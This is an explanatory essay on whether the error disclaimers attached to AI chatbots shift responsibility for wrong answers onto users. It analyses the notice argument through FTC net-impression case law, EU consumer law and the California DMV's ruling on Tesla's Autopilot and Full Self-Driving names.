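# When Disclaimers About AI Errors Stop Shifting Responsibility to Users

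## What AI error warnings say and what they are supposed to do

An AI disclaimer is any statement in which a company tells people that its system's output may be wrong, or that the company is not responsible for it. Most consumer chatbots carry one. The best known is the line under the text box in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Google shows similar lines beneath Gemini and the AI-written summaries in its search engine. Providers are the companies that make and offer such systems, and deployers are businesses that use them to deal with their own customers, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website. When something goes wrong, both can argue that the user knew the answer might be false, relied on it anyway, and so must bear the result. Courts have accepted that argument in some cases and rejected it in others.

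### Why language models give confident wrong answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind these products, writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its vast training text. That basic step does not check the text against the facts. On a subject that the training text covers well, the likely continuation is usually true. On an obscure or recent subject, the model still produces a likely-sounding continuation that is just as fluent. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* describes this as filling in gaps with something plausible, and tells readers to expect more of it when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very specific or complex, or when the answer depends on recent information. Output that is fluent and plausible but false or without basis in its sources is usually called a hallucination.

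Search tools reduce a model's need to guess, but OpenAI adds in the same guide that ChatGPT can still misunderstand or misquote a source it cites. An answer's tone is also a poor sign of its accuracy. A person who half remembers a date will usually hesitate, but OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* acknowledges that a model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. Providers cannot reliably identify wrong answers in advance, so they attach the same warning to all of them.

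### The wording now in use

The line under ChatGPT's text box is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", as quoted in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* (2025). In May 2023 it was "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which the programmer Simon Willison called clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023). OpenAI has since dropped the list of subjects and added an instruction to check. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, contain a longer version, in which users agree that output "may not always be accurate" and that they must evaluate it before using or sharing it.

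Anthropic's undated help article *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users not to treat the company's chatbot, Claude, "as a singular source of truth" and to scrutinise its high-stakes advice. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and still carried that date when the archiving site ConductAtlas checked them on 21 October 2026. They caution that outputs may contain material errors "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". This wording is more useful than that of most of its rivals because it warns users about the detail and specificity that make a wrong answer convincing.

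Google shows a persistent footnote in Gemini, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes. It has repeatedly changed the notice for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), a small "Check important info" notice appeared in April 2025, and by November Google was testing a much larger one that read "Double-check important information" and had a button to learn more. Popular Science's *Study* quotes another version of the fine print, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". Google's undated help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, states more bluntly that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

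Microsoft's warning went furthest. In its terms for the Copilot assistant, dated 24 October 2025, Microsoft describes the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells people not to rely on it for important advice, according to Windows Central. People ridiculed the clause because Microsoft was marketing Copilot as a tool for work. A spokesperson then called the phrase "legacy language" from the product's early days in the Bing search engine and, ITPro reported, promised to change it in the next update.

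The warnings that users see beside the answers are all generic, with the same wording whether an answer is right or wrong. A specific warning would tell the user which answer, topic or step is likely to be wrong, or how to check it. The difference matters because most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so a generic warning may add little. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Respondents also marked parts of sample notices as "helpful" or "not helpful". Four people liked the words "Verify the results" for each one who disliked them, while plain reminders that AI makes mistakes were much less popular. Liking a notice doesn't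 mean acting on it, and three of the paper's five authors work for Google, which writes such notices.

### Where a company can put a disclaimer

The warning under the chat box reaches people while they are using the product, whatever they ask. A clause in the terms of use reaches them when they sign up, if at all, and takes effect through their agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, using the service counts as agreeing. A qualifier in an advertisement appears next to a promotional claim, so it reaches people who may not have tried the product.

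The model writes the hedges inside its answers, so they can fit the question in a way that a footer cannot. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the 16 April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 includes instructions to remind people who ask about legal or financial matters that Claude is not a lawyer or financial advisor, and to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. The weakness of these hedges is that the model that makes a mistake also determines whether a caveat appears, so a model that is confidently wrong may omit one where the user needs it.

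### Four legal jobs

A disclaimer's placement does not determine its legal effect. Lawyers use disclaimers for at least four purposes, and the same sentence can achieve one but not another.

A disclaimer may qualify an advertising claim. On its help page for AI Overviews, Google promotes them as able to "take the work out of searching" and adds a little further down that AI responses may include mistakes. Readers who absorb both statements will understand that the summaries save effort but are sometimes wrong. The disclaimer fails to qualify the claim if readers absorb only the promotion, even if the disclaimer is accurate. Under US law against deceptive advertising, the test is the net impression, meaning what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole message, including the fine print.

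A disclaimer may warn of a danger, as a label on a medicine bottle does. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google tells users not to rely on Gemini's responses as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. A warning works by giving people information that lets them avoid the harm. It doesn't require their agreement, but it does nothing for people who never take it in.

A contract clause allocates loss by consent. OpenAI's users, for example, accept that any use of its outputs is "at your sole risk". Courts often hold people to terms they had a fair chance to read but did not, so a clause can shift a loss without informing anyone, which a warning cannot do. But a contract generally binds only its parties.

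Finally, a disclaimer may signal that an output is not an assertion of fact. This matters most in defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation, where a company can argue in its defense that no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact. Google tells Gemini users that responses "don't represent Google's views, and should not be attributed to Google". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that if such a notice is effective, a user who repeats the falsehood may be more exposed to liability, because the notice warned them that it might be untrue. A court may also reject the disclaimer, as a regional court in Munich did in May 2026 when it barred Google from repeating falsehoods about certain publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), the court reasoned that the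 summaries evaluate and combine existing material into new statements, which it treated as Google's own.

### The notice argument

In 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a document with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Willison recorded a common reaction at the time, that the lawyer should have read the warning, which was on every page. Google made a similar argument in Munich, but the court held that telling people to check the summaries did not relieve the company of responsibility for them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats OpenAI's October 2025 change to its usage policies as part of an effort to protect itself from liability, and notes that ChatGPT went on drafting contracts for anyone who asked.

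These notices are meant to do more than reduce liability. Microsoft's design guide *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's disclaimer as a way to reduce overreliance, and cautions that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. A company could still cite a notice in its legal defence even if the notice did nothing to reduce overreliance.

Set out in full, the reasoning from "we warned you" to "it is your responsibility" has five premises:

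1. The company's message as a whole, advertising and product design included, conveyed the risk of error.
2. The user could have noticed and understood the warning.
3. The user could have acted on it at reasonable cost, so relying on the answer was the user's choice.
4. Where the shift rests on a contract, the terms of that contract were fair.
5. The duty is one that a company can pass on, and the person harmed is the person who received the warning.

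Therefore, responsibility for the harm moves from the company to the user.

This is the notice argument, and it has some merit. People do take on risks knowingly, and nobody expects a weather service to pay damages for every wrong forecast. But each premise supports a different part of the argument.

An error warning is only part of what a company tells users about its product. In 2023 OpenAI warned new users on ChatGPT's home page that the chatbot might get things wrong, while advertising "Instant Answers" in its Google Play listing. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* points out this contrast. Even an accurate and sensible warning may also appear where few users will read it. Anthropic prints its warranty disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that you see it", but places it under the eleventh heading of its terms.

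A warning gives users a choice mainly if they can check the answer with reasonable effort. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, separates scepticism (doubting the answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). A warning may lead people to doubt an answer without leading them to check it. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. These figures are self-reported, so the true rate of checking is probably lower. Some said that checking defeated the purpose, because they used AI to be quick. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but the researchers point out that this misses errors that look plausible.

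The fairness of a company's terms matters only when the company relies on an agreement with the user. A company can instead argue that the user was informed of the risk and freely chose to take it, and that argument doesn't depend on whether the terms are fair. If the user learned nothing from the warning, the company can rely only on the contract, so the fairness of its terms becomes central.

The last premise has two parts, and either can be false on its own. The law does not let companies shift every duty to users, and the person harmed is not always the user. The Munich publishers had not relied on the AI's output. Someone else's search produced a false statement about them, and advising that searcher to double-check did nothing to protect the publishers.

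If any premise that applies to a case is false, the argument fails in that case, but the company is not necessarily liable. An injured person still has to establish a legal claim, and the provider may have defences unrelated to its warnings. In the United States, one possible defence is Section 230, a statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether the statute covers a chatbot's answers, which the user's prompt helps to shape.

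"Responsibility" in the conclusion can also mean either legal liability or moral responsibility. Legal liability concerns whether a court or regulator can make someone pay, correct a statement or stop doing something. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame and who owes the injured person an apology or help. A company might behave badly and still escape liability through a well-drafted clause, or it might have to pay for a defect that reasonable care would not have caught.

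Either kind of responsibility can be shared. Most US states divide damages for negligence by comparative fault, so if a user loses $100,000 and a jury finds the user 40% to blame, the user recovers $60,000. Blame can also be shared, though less precisely. The New York court sanctioned a lawyer for failing in his duty to a judge, which is consistent with thinking that OpenAI should have warned him better. A user's carelessness therefore doesn't establish that responsibility has shifted to the user, because both parties may be responsible.

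## Net impression: judging the warning together with the advertising

The notice argument rests on the claim that the company communicated the risk of error through everything it said and showed. Under American deceptive advertising law, judges test this by the net impression, and for decades they have applied the test to companies that printed a true warning and later relied on it in court. The leading cases concern internet access, hair removal, cheese and satellite television, but regulators have since applied the same reasoning to AI products, including Tesla's driver assistance.

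The test determines whether a company deceived people, but not who pays when a user loses money on a wrong answer. Private individuals cannot sue under the federal statute. Still, a company that misled its customers about its product's reliability can hardly argue that they knowingly accepted the risk.

### The three elements of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, enforces a statute that forbids deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) defined deception in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressman that courts still cite. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

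The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead people, not that it actually misled anyone. Sellers are not liable for unreasonable readings, such as a few people's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But they are liable if a practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

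The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with most claims about health, safety or what a product is for. A claim can also be material because it affects what people do after they buy. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which misled people who already owned the car. This matters for chatbots because the harm usually comes when somebody acts on an answer, long after signing up.

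The FTC does not have to prove that a claim is literally false. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, confirmed that it also need not show fraudulent intent or damage. A company may therefore have deceived people even if its marketing team sincerely believed the slogan and its legal team wrote an accurate warning.

### A true warning on the back of a cheque

Between January 1999 and the middle of 2000, four related companies mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access to American individuals and small businesses. Each offer included a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice, with columns for an account number and a discount. Under the terms in small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 recipients cashed it, and the companies added $19.95 or $29.95 a month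 to their phone bills, although fewer than 1% of them ever logged on.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), Judge O'Scannlain held for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a mailing containing a cheque was deceptive even though its small print was true. From the front, the cheque looked like a refund on an old account. The back accurately described the deal, but most people had no reason to turn it over.

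In their defence, the companies offered a consumer study in which 87.9% of the 256 participants who had read the back of the cheque understood that cashing it meant buying the service. The court gave the study little weight because it showed only that people can understand small print once somebody points them to it. A company defending an AI disclaimer could easily produce a similar study, since "can make mistakes" is easy to understand. That study would also fail to show whether people notice the disclaimer, which depends on its size, placement and wording.

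The trial court and O'Scannlain's panel both decided the question of deception without a trial. In *FTC v. AMG Capital Management, LLC*, a later Ninth Circuit case about loan terms, Judge Bea objected to letting judges find deception as a matter of law, and accepted the result only because precedent compelled it. The cheque case was easy because 225,000 customers paid and almost none used the service. Bea's objection has more force when there is little evidence of what people understood, as will often be true with a chatbot.

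### What a qualifier has to do

Removatron sold beauty salons a machine for about $4,000 that sent radio waves down tweezers while they gripped a hair. It advertised the hair removal as permanent and "clinically tested", and salons charged customers around $35 an hour. During sales, the company told buyers that the machine would not work for everyone and that permanent results took several treatments, and it relied on these qualifications.

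In *Removatron International Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Bownes (1989) rejected the seller's disclaimers about its hair-removal machine. He was writing for the First Circuit, which covers most of New England. A disclaimer protects an advertiser only if it is "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leaves people with an accurate impression. Telling buyers that they would need several treatments only told them when to expect permanent results. Telling them that the machine would not work for everyone only stated what people already assume about any product.

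The second of those reasons is the biggest problem for the standard AI warning, since nearly everyone already expects AI to make some mistakes. If an advertisement has persuaded a customer that errors are rare, the notice doesn't change that belief, because a product that rarely fails still makes mistakes. A provider can fairly reply that people who already expect mistakes don't believe the product is perfect, and that if the advertising never suggested how often it fails, the notice has nothing to correct. Removatron lost because its advertising had made a definite promise, so whether a notice is enough depends on what the rest of the company's message led people to expect.

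The FTC instead ordered a disclosure that directly addressed buyers' mistaken belief that the machine removed hair permanently. For five years, any advertisement saying that the machine removed hair had to state, in type at least as large as the largest type in the advertisement, that no reliable evidence showed more than temporary removal.

Disclaimers that deny the advertised claim outright do no better. Two infomercials in the early 2000s promoted coral calcium and a supplement called Supreme Greens as cures for cancer, heart disease and much else, and brought in about $54 million and $14.7 million respectively. The sellers argued that disclaimers had told viewers that the shows expressed the speakers' opinions and that the products were not intended to treat any disease. Judge Thompson (2010), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Direct Marketing Concepts, Inc*, found almost no evidence that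 these disclaimers had aired. The court reasoned that even if they had, claiming that studies prove a cure and then saying that the product does not cure the disease leaves an impression of "nonsense, not clarity".

So the cases distinguish qualifiers that clarify a claim from qualifiers that contradict it. A clarifying qualifier tells readers which of several possible meanings the company intended, and they can believe both the claim and the qualifier. When a qualifier contradicts the claim, readers have to disbelieve one of them, and most will disbelieve the one in small type. Microsoft's "entertainment purposes" clause for Copilot contradicted its marketing in this way.

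The sellers in the calcium case had to give up more than $48 million, and the cheque companies $17.7 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to obtain such sums from federal courts does not authorise them. The FTC can still use the provision to seek orders against deceptive claims, but it now has a harder time getting money.

### When the words are all true

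Kraft got into trouble over a campaign that made few, if any, false statements. In the mid-1980s it was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices, and it responded by advertising that each Kraft Single was made from five ounces of milk and that children need calcium. The advertisements showed milk filling a glass up to a five-ounce mark. But processing removes about 30% of the calcium in the milk, and most imitation slices had about as much calcium as Kraft's.

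The FTC found that Kraft's advertising falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than an imitation slice. In March 1987 Kraft had added a line stating that one slice has 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The FTC's hearing judge found the line too confusing and inconspicuous to dispel the impression, and the Seventh Circuit enforced the FTC's order in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, an opinion by Judge Flaum (1992). Kraft's line was more informative than any of the standard AI notices because it gave an exact figure for the quality that the advertisement exaggerated, but it still didn't correct the impression left by a picture of milk. By the same reasoning, a footer may do little to correct the impression left by an interface that presents every answer in the same assured tone, although a court would first have to accept that the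 tone is part of what the company represents.

Kraft's main objection on appeal was that the FTC had decided what the advertisements implied by watching them, without first asking consumers. Kraft argued that five commissioners do not represent the public well and that an advertiser cannot predict how they will interpret an advertisement. Flaum found this compelling as policy but rejected it as law, because the FTC may rely on its own analysis as long as the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. Kraft also cited a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying if they learned about the lost calcium. The court gave more weight to the fact that Kraft had kept running the campaign while sales grew, even though a television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group had all raised concerns.

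### When the disclosures held up

Companies sometimes win these cases. The FTC's most instructive loss is *Federal Trade Commission v. DIRECTV, Inc* (2018), in the Northern District of California, where the agency sought $3.95 billion. It argued that the satellite television company had advertised a low monthly price while hiding in fine print that the price lasted 12 months, that the contract ran for 24, and that leaving early cost $20 for each remaining month.

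Judge Haywood Gilliam examined the one print advertisement that the FTC's main expert had tested, a 2013 page headed "Best Offer Ever". It gave each price as a 12-month price. Bold capitals directly below the packages stated that every offer required a 24-month agreement, and the page repeated this further down. The bottom of the page listed the regular prices and, in bold, the cancellation fee. Gilliam found that a reasonable reader would understand the terms correctly.

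He also relied on how people buy satellite television. They typically take 45 to 90 days to decide and must go through a detailed sign-up by phone or online, so they can be expected to read more than the headline.

The FTC's survey evidence failed because, as Gilliam pointed out, it did not show that the advertisement was likely to mislead anyone. The FTC's expert, the marketing professor Tülin Erdem, had shown that people understood the terms better in a version she redesigned. Similarly, a researcher who designs a better chatbot warning has not proved that the present one is deceptive.

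DirecTV's win was limited. The FTC lost in large part because its proof was weak, as it had challenged more than 40,000 advertisements but analysed only a handful. Gilliam did not rule for DirecTV on the website claims, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *StayADvised* (2018) noted, and the rest of the case ended that October with the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Voluntarily Dismissing the Action* (2018). The disclosures also clarified the offer rather than contradicting it, since an offer can include both a 12-month price and a 24-month contract.

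An AI provider could find some support in DirecTV, because the provider's warning is visible whenever the customer uses the product. But its users don't spend 45 days considering an answer. The FTC's 1983 statement also supports both sides. It said the agency would look closely before bringing cases about products that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. A chatbot is cheap and used daily, but it isn't easy to evaluate, since people mostly ask it questions to which they don't know the answer.

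*Intuit* does not settle the dispute over its own qualifier. Intuit advertised an edition of its TurboTax software as free, usually with a note that it was for "simple tax returns". Most American taxpayers do not have a simple return as Intuit defined it, and many people could not have known whether theirs qualified. The FTC concluded that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. "Check important info" has a similar weakness, because users have to work out which information is important.

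In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the order without deciding whether the advertisements were deceptive. It held that the Constitution requires the FTC to bring such claims in federal court instead of before its own in-house judge. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes this as a fundamental disruption of the agency's playbook in that circuit. The ruling leaves the test for deception unchanged but may affect how it is applied. In *Kraft* and *Removatron* the FTC ruled on the advertisements itself, and the appeals courts deferred to its reading. A federal trial judge, like Gilliam, does not owe the FTC that deference.

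### Front labels and back labels

Consumers who sue on their own behalf use state law. Many of these suits begin in California, where the argument is often about packaging. Two Ninth Circuit decisions set out when text on the back of a package may explain claims on the front.

In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), parents sued over Fruit Juice Snacks for toddlers. The front of the package showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice inside was white grape juice from concentrate, and the main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. Gerber pointed to the ingredient list, which was accurate. The court let the suit proceed, holding that reasonable consumers do not have to check a misleading front against the small print, because they expect the ingredient list to confirm the claims on the front.

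In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the court reached the opposite result and upheld the dismissal of a suit over a shampoo label. The front carried the words "Nature Fusion" and a picture of an avocado on a leaf, and the plaintiff said he had taken the shampoo to be all or mostly natural. The court thought the phrase could mean that, or could mean a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients. Because the front was ambiguous, the back label could clarify it, and the back listed both kinds of ingredients. The plaintiff had a consumer survey, but the respondents had not seen the back label.

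A company may therefore rely on its small print to clarify an ambiguous claim but not to contradict a plainly false one. In *McGinity* the ambiguity helped the company, because the court expected an uncertain buyer to check the back of the bottle. Under the FTC's policy, however, an ambiguous claim can count against the company if a significant minority of consumers reasonably takes the false meaning and the qualifier does not reach them.

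The timing of the warning also matters. The FTC's position is that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A deceptive advertisement for an AI subscription could therefore break the law even if customers find the warning under the text box after paying.

### Puffery

Advertisers also defend their claims as puffery, which is boasting so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. The law mostly leaves puffery alone. The sellers of coral calcium tried this defence, but Thompson answered that "specific and measurable" claims, which can be true or false, are not puffery. The claim that a product cures cancer is specific and measurable.

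Whether a claim counts as puffery depends on context. One company described its television antenna as an "electronic miracle", and the FTC refused to treat this as puffery because the surrounding claims led people to take it seriously. Presenting a claim as an opinion doesn't necessarily protect a company either. The FTC generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts.

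An AI company cannot easily combine a puffery defence with the argument that its warning gave users notice. If its accuracy slogan was puffery, then by the company's own account reasonable people ignored it, and the slogan made no claim for the warning to qualify. The warning must then be judged on its own against whatever the product itself suggests about its reliability.

### One warning beside three taglines

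Suppose a company sells an assistant called Tern for personal tax questions. On a fair test, Tern answers 80% of questions correctly, while qualified accountants answer 95% correctly. The usual disclaimer appears under the text box, "Tern can make mistakes, so check important information." The company tries three taglines.

"Taxes, reimagined" is puffery. It contains no testable claim, so the line under the box is the only statement about accuracy the customer gets. Unless the rest of the product suggests otherwise, the net impression is that Tern is a handy tool that is sometimes wrong, so the first premise of the notice argument probably holds.

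"Tax answers you can count on" is ambiguous. It could mean that Tern is usually right, or that a customer can file a return based on its answers. The warning is consistent with the first meaning and counts against the second, so it clarifies the tagline. The company could cite *McGinity* in a private suit in California and would have a decent chance. It would do worse against the FTC if a survey showed that, after seeing the tagline and the warning together, say, a quarter of customers still thought it safe to file without checking. Whether the advertising misleads customers despite the warning depends on the evidence.

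"As accurate as your accountant" is a specific, measurable and false claim, and the warning does not correct it, because accountants make mistakes too. A customer can believe both sentences and conclude that Tern gets about 5 answers in 100 wrong, when the real figure is 20. Removatron made the same mistake. A warning that gave the true error rate would correct this belief, but it would also contradict the tagline, so the company would do better to drop the tagline.

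If Tern did match accountants and the company had tests to prove it, the same tagline and warning would both be honest. The warning is worded the same way in every version of the example, so a court cannot tell from the warning alone whether the customer was on notice.

### The average consumer in the European Union

The EU's equivalent is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under it, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the information is correct. In either case, the practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. As in the United States, advertisers may exaggerate in ways nobody takes literally, and a company that targets a vulnerable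 group has to consider that group's average member.

The EU and US tests differ mainly in how a court identifies the consumer. Under the directive's preamble, national judges decide how a typical person would react, rather than applying a statistical test. The FTC can win by showing that the claim misled a significant minority. A European company can answer that this minority was less careful than the average consumer, so the EU test is somewhat more favorable to companies that rely on disclaimers.

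The EU's average-consumer standard is less favourable to companies than it may look. In *Teekanne* (2015), a food-labelling case that used the same standard, a German company sold tea in a box showing raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained neither. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that careful shoppers read ingredient lists, but held that even an accurate list may fail to correct a false impression created by the rest of the packaging. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it added that courts may take account of cognitive biases that can impair an average consumer's decisions. A consumer advocate could use that ruling to argue that even attentive people stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every AI answer.

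The phrase "transactional decision" may create a difficulty for claims about AI. It covers decisions to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product and, under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, to continue using an online service. Trusting a particular answer about a tax deduction fits less easily, because that is a decision about taxes. The American test covers that decision more directly, because it requires only that the claim be likely to affect a consumer's conduct regarding the product.

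## AI products advertised as reliable and labelled as fallible

One of the clearest rulings on an AI product sold as capable but labelled as fallible is about Tesla's driver-assistance software. For years Tesla sold the software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and defended the names by pointing out that it had told drivers to stay attentive. On 16 December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, decided that both names were misleading and broke state law.

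### Tesla's names and Tesla's warnings

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, where the car can make any journey without human help. Tesla's software was at Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Yet according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website from May 2021 described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" while the person in the driver's seat did nothing.

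The DMV filed formal accusations in November 2023, and Juliet Cox, a state administrative law judge, heard the case over five days in July 2025. Tesla's lawyer told the hearing that the company had communicated "clearly and consistently", EVMagz reported. Tesla also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that the sentence about trips described what the company hoped to achieve later.

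Cox rejected these arguments. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the sentence about trips was in the present tense, and Tesla's copy suggested that only "legal reasons" kept its cars from full autonomy. Cox called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". In a passage that The Daily Dot quotes, Cox said that what the name led consumers to believe was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter". The warnings could not help Tesla much after that finding, because a reminder to keep watching the road contradicts the product's name.

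"Autopilot" was a closer call. Tesla had long maintained that the word refers to the system in an aeroplane, which does most of the flying but still needs a pilot. Cox accepted that the name was not plainly false, but a reasonable person could also take it to mean that the car did not need their constant attention. Cox placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. In the shampoo case, *McGinity*, ambiguity on the front of the bottle helped the seller because a puzzled buyer could read the back, but here ambiguity counted against the seller. One reason to treat the cases differently is that a driver who misunderstands the name may not feel puzzled, and so has no reason to look for the small print.

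Cox also considered surveys of how people understood the marketing. Tesla's own polling expert found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject and does not give the wording of the questions, so the figure should be treated with some caution. If it is roughly right, it is well above what the FTC would need to show that a significant minority was misled. In a 1973 case about tyre advertising, a federal appeals court accepted 10 to 15% as enough.

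The price also weakens the argument that nobody takes the name literally. Tesla charged as much as $15,000 for the "Full Self-Driving" option, according to Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the firm filed for a Tesla owner in Kentucky. It is harder for a company to call a slogan harmless exaggeration when the slogan is also the name of the product it sold.

### The penalty and what Tesla changed

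Cox proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. Tesla called this draconian. Cox answered that without the penalty there was no reason to think Tesla would stop. Cox declined to order repayments to customers because the case had not established a measurable loss. The DMV then softened the proposal by permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

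Tesla had two ways to comply, according to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*. It could stop using "Autopilot" for systems below Level 3, the level at which a car begins to monitor the road as well as steer, or it could improve the cars until the name was accurate. The DMV did not offer Tesla the option of keeping the name and adding a clearer warning.

In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada and replaced the $8,000 purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. The California DMV confirmed on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla would keep its licences.

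The agency also accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name Tesla had adopted after the accusations. That was more lenient than the case law suggests. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving (2025)*, a law article, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, Tesla included, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. By that usage, the new name contradicts itself. However, anyone who reads the claim now also reads the qualifier, and "supervised" describes what drivers have to do. The DMV's acceptance settled a licensing dispute, and a court judging the name under the net-impression test could still disagree.

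Four days before the DMV's confirmation, Tesla sued to overturn the finding, in the Superior Court of California according to Heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. It argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and had never proved that anyone was confused about whether the cars needed a human at the wheel. The first point may show that the agency was slow, but car buyers learn nothing from an agency's silence. The second is stronger, since the FTC lost much of its case against DirecTV for lack of proof about what people understood. But DirecTV's disclosures were accurate, prominent and compatible with the offer. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) linked to a report that Tesla was dropping "Self-Driving" to appease regulators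 in Europe.

### What Tesla told the regulator

Tesla's letters to the DMV show what a more useful warning would have looked like. On 20 November 2020, according to Migliaccio & Rathod's complaint, Tesla's lawyers wrote that its feature for city streets might fail to recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris, bad weather and large junctions without signals, and that the driver might have to step in without any alert from the car. A driver who had read this would know to take over near a parked fire engine, which they would not learn from an instruction to "stay attentive".

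In December 2020 Tesla's lawyers told the DMV that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving Capability was an autonomous system. That same month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told *Business Insider* that he was "extremely confident" that Tesla would reach Level 5 the next year. In March 2021 the DMV asked the director of Autopilot software about such predictions. According to the agency's memo of the call, he replied that Musk's tweet did "not match engineering reality". A plaintiff selected this evidence, but the letters and memo became public through records requests. They make it hard to attribute the optimistic claims to an honest misunderstanding by the marketing department.

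In October 2021, a television host asked Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, whether it was enough for Tesla to tell drivers that they had to stay engaged. "No, that's not enough," Homendy answered, explaining that Tesla was calling the product full self-driving and people were misusing it.

### Where the qualifier helped, and where the class fell apart

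Tesla's statements that drivers must pay attention did protect it against its investors. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company and Musk in an investor suit over claims about the safety of its technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges reasoned that Tesla had said the system needed a "fully attentive driver", so Musk's claim, read fairly, was that a driver is safer with the technology than without it, not that the car drives better than a human on its own.

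That decision came two weeks before the DMV's, and the two are consistent. "Safer" doesn't specify a comparison, and the statement about an attentive driver supplies one. "Full self-driving" has no similar ambiguity for the statement to resolve. The investors also had to meet the separate requirements of securities law, and they lost partly because they had not pleaded enough about Musk's representations.

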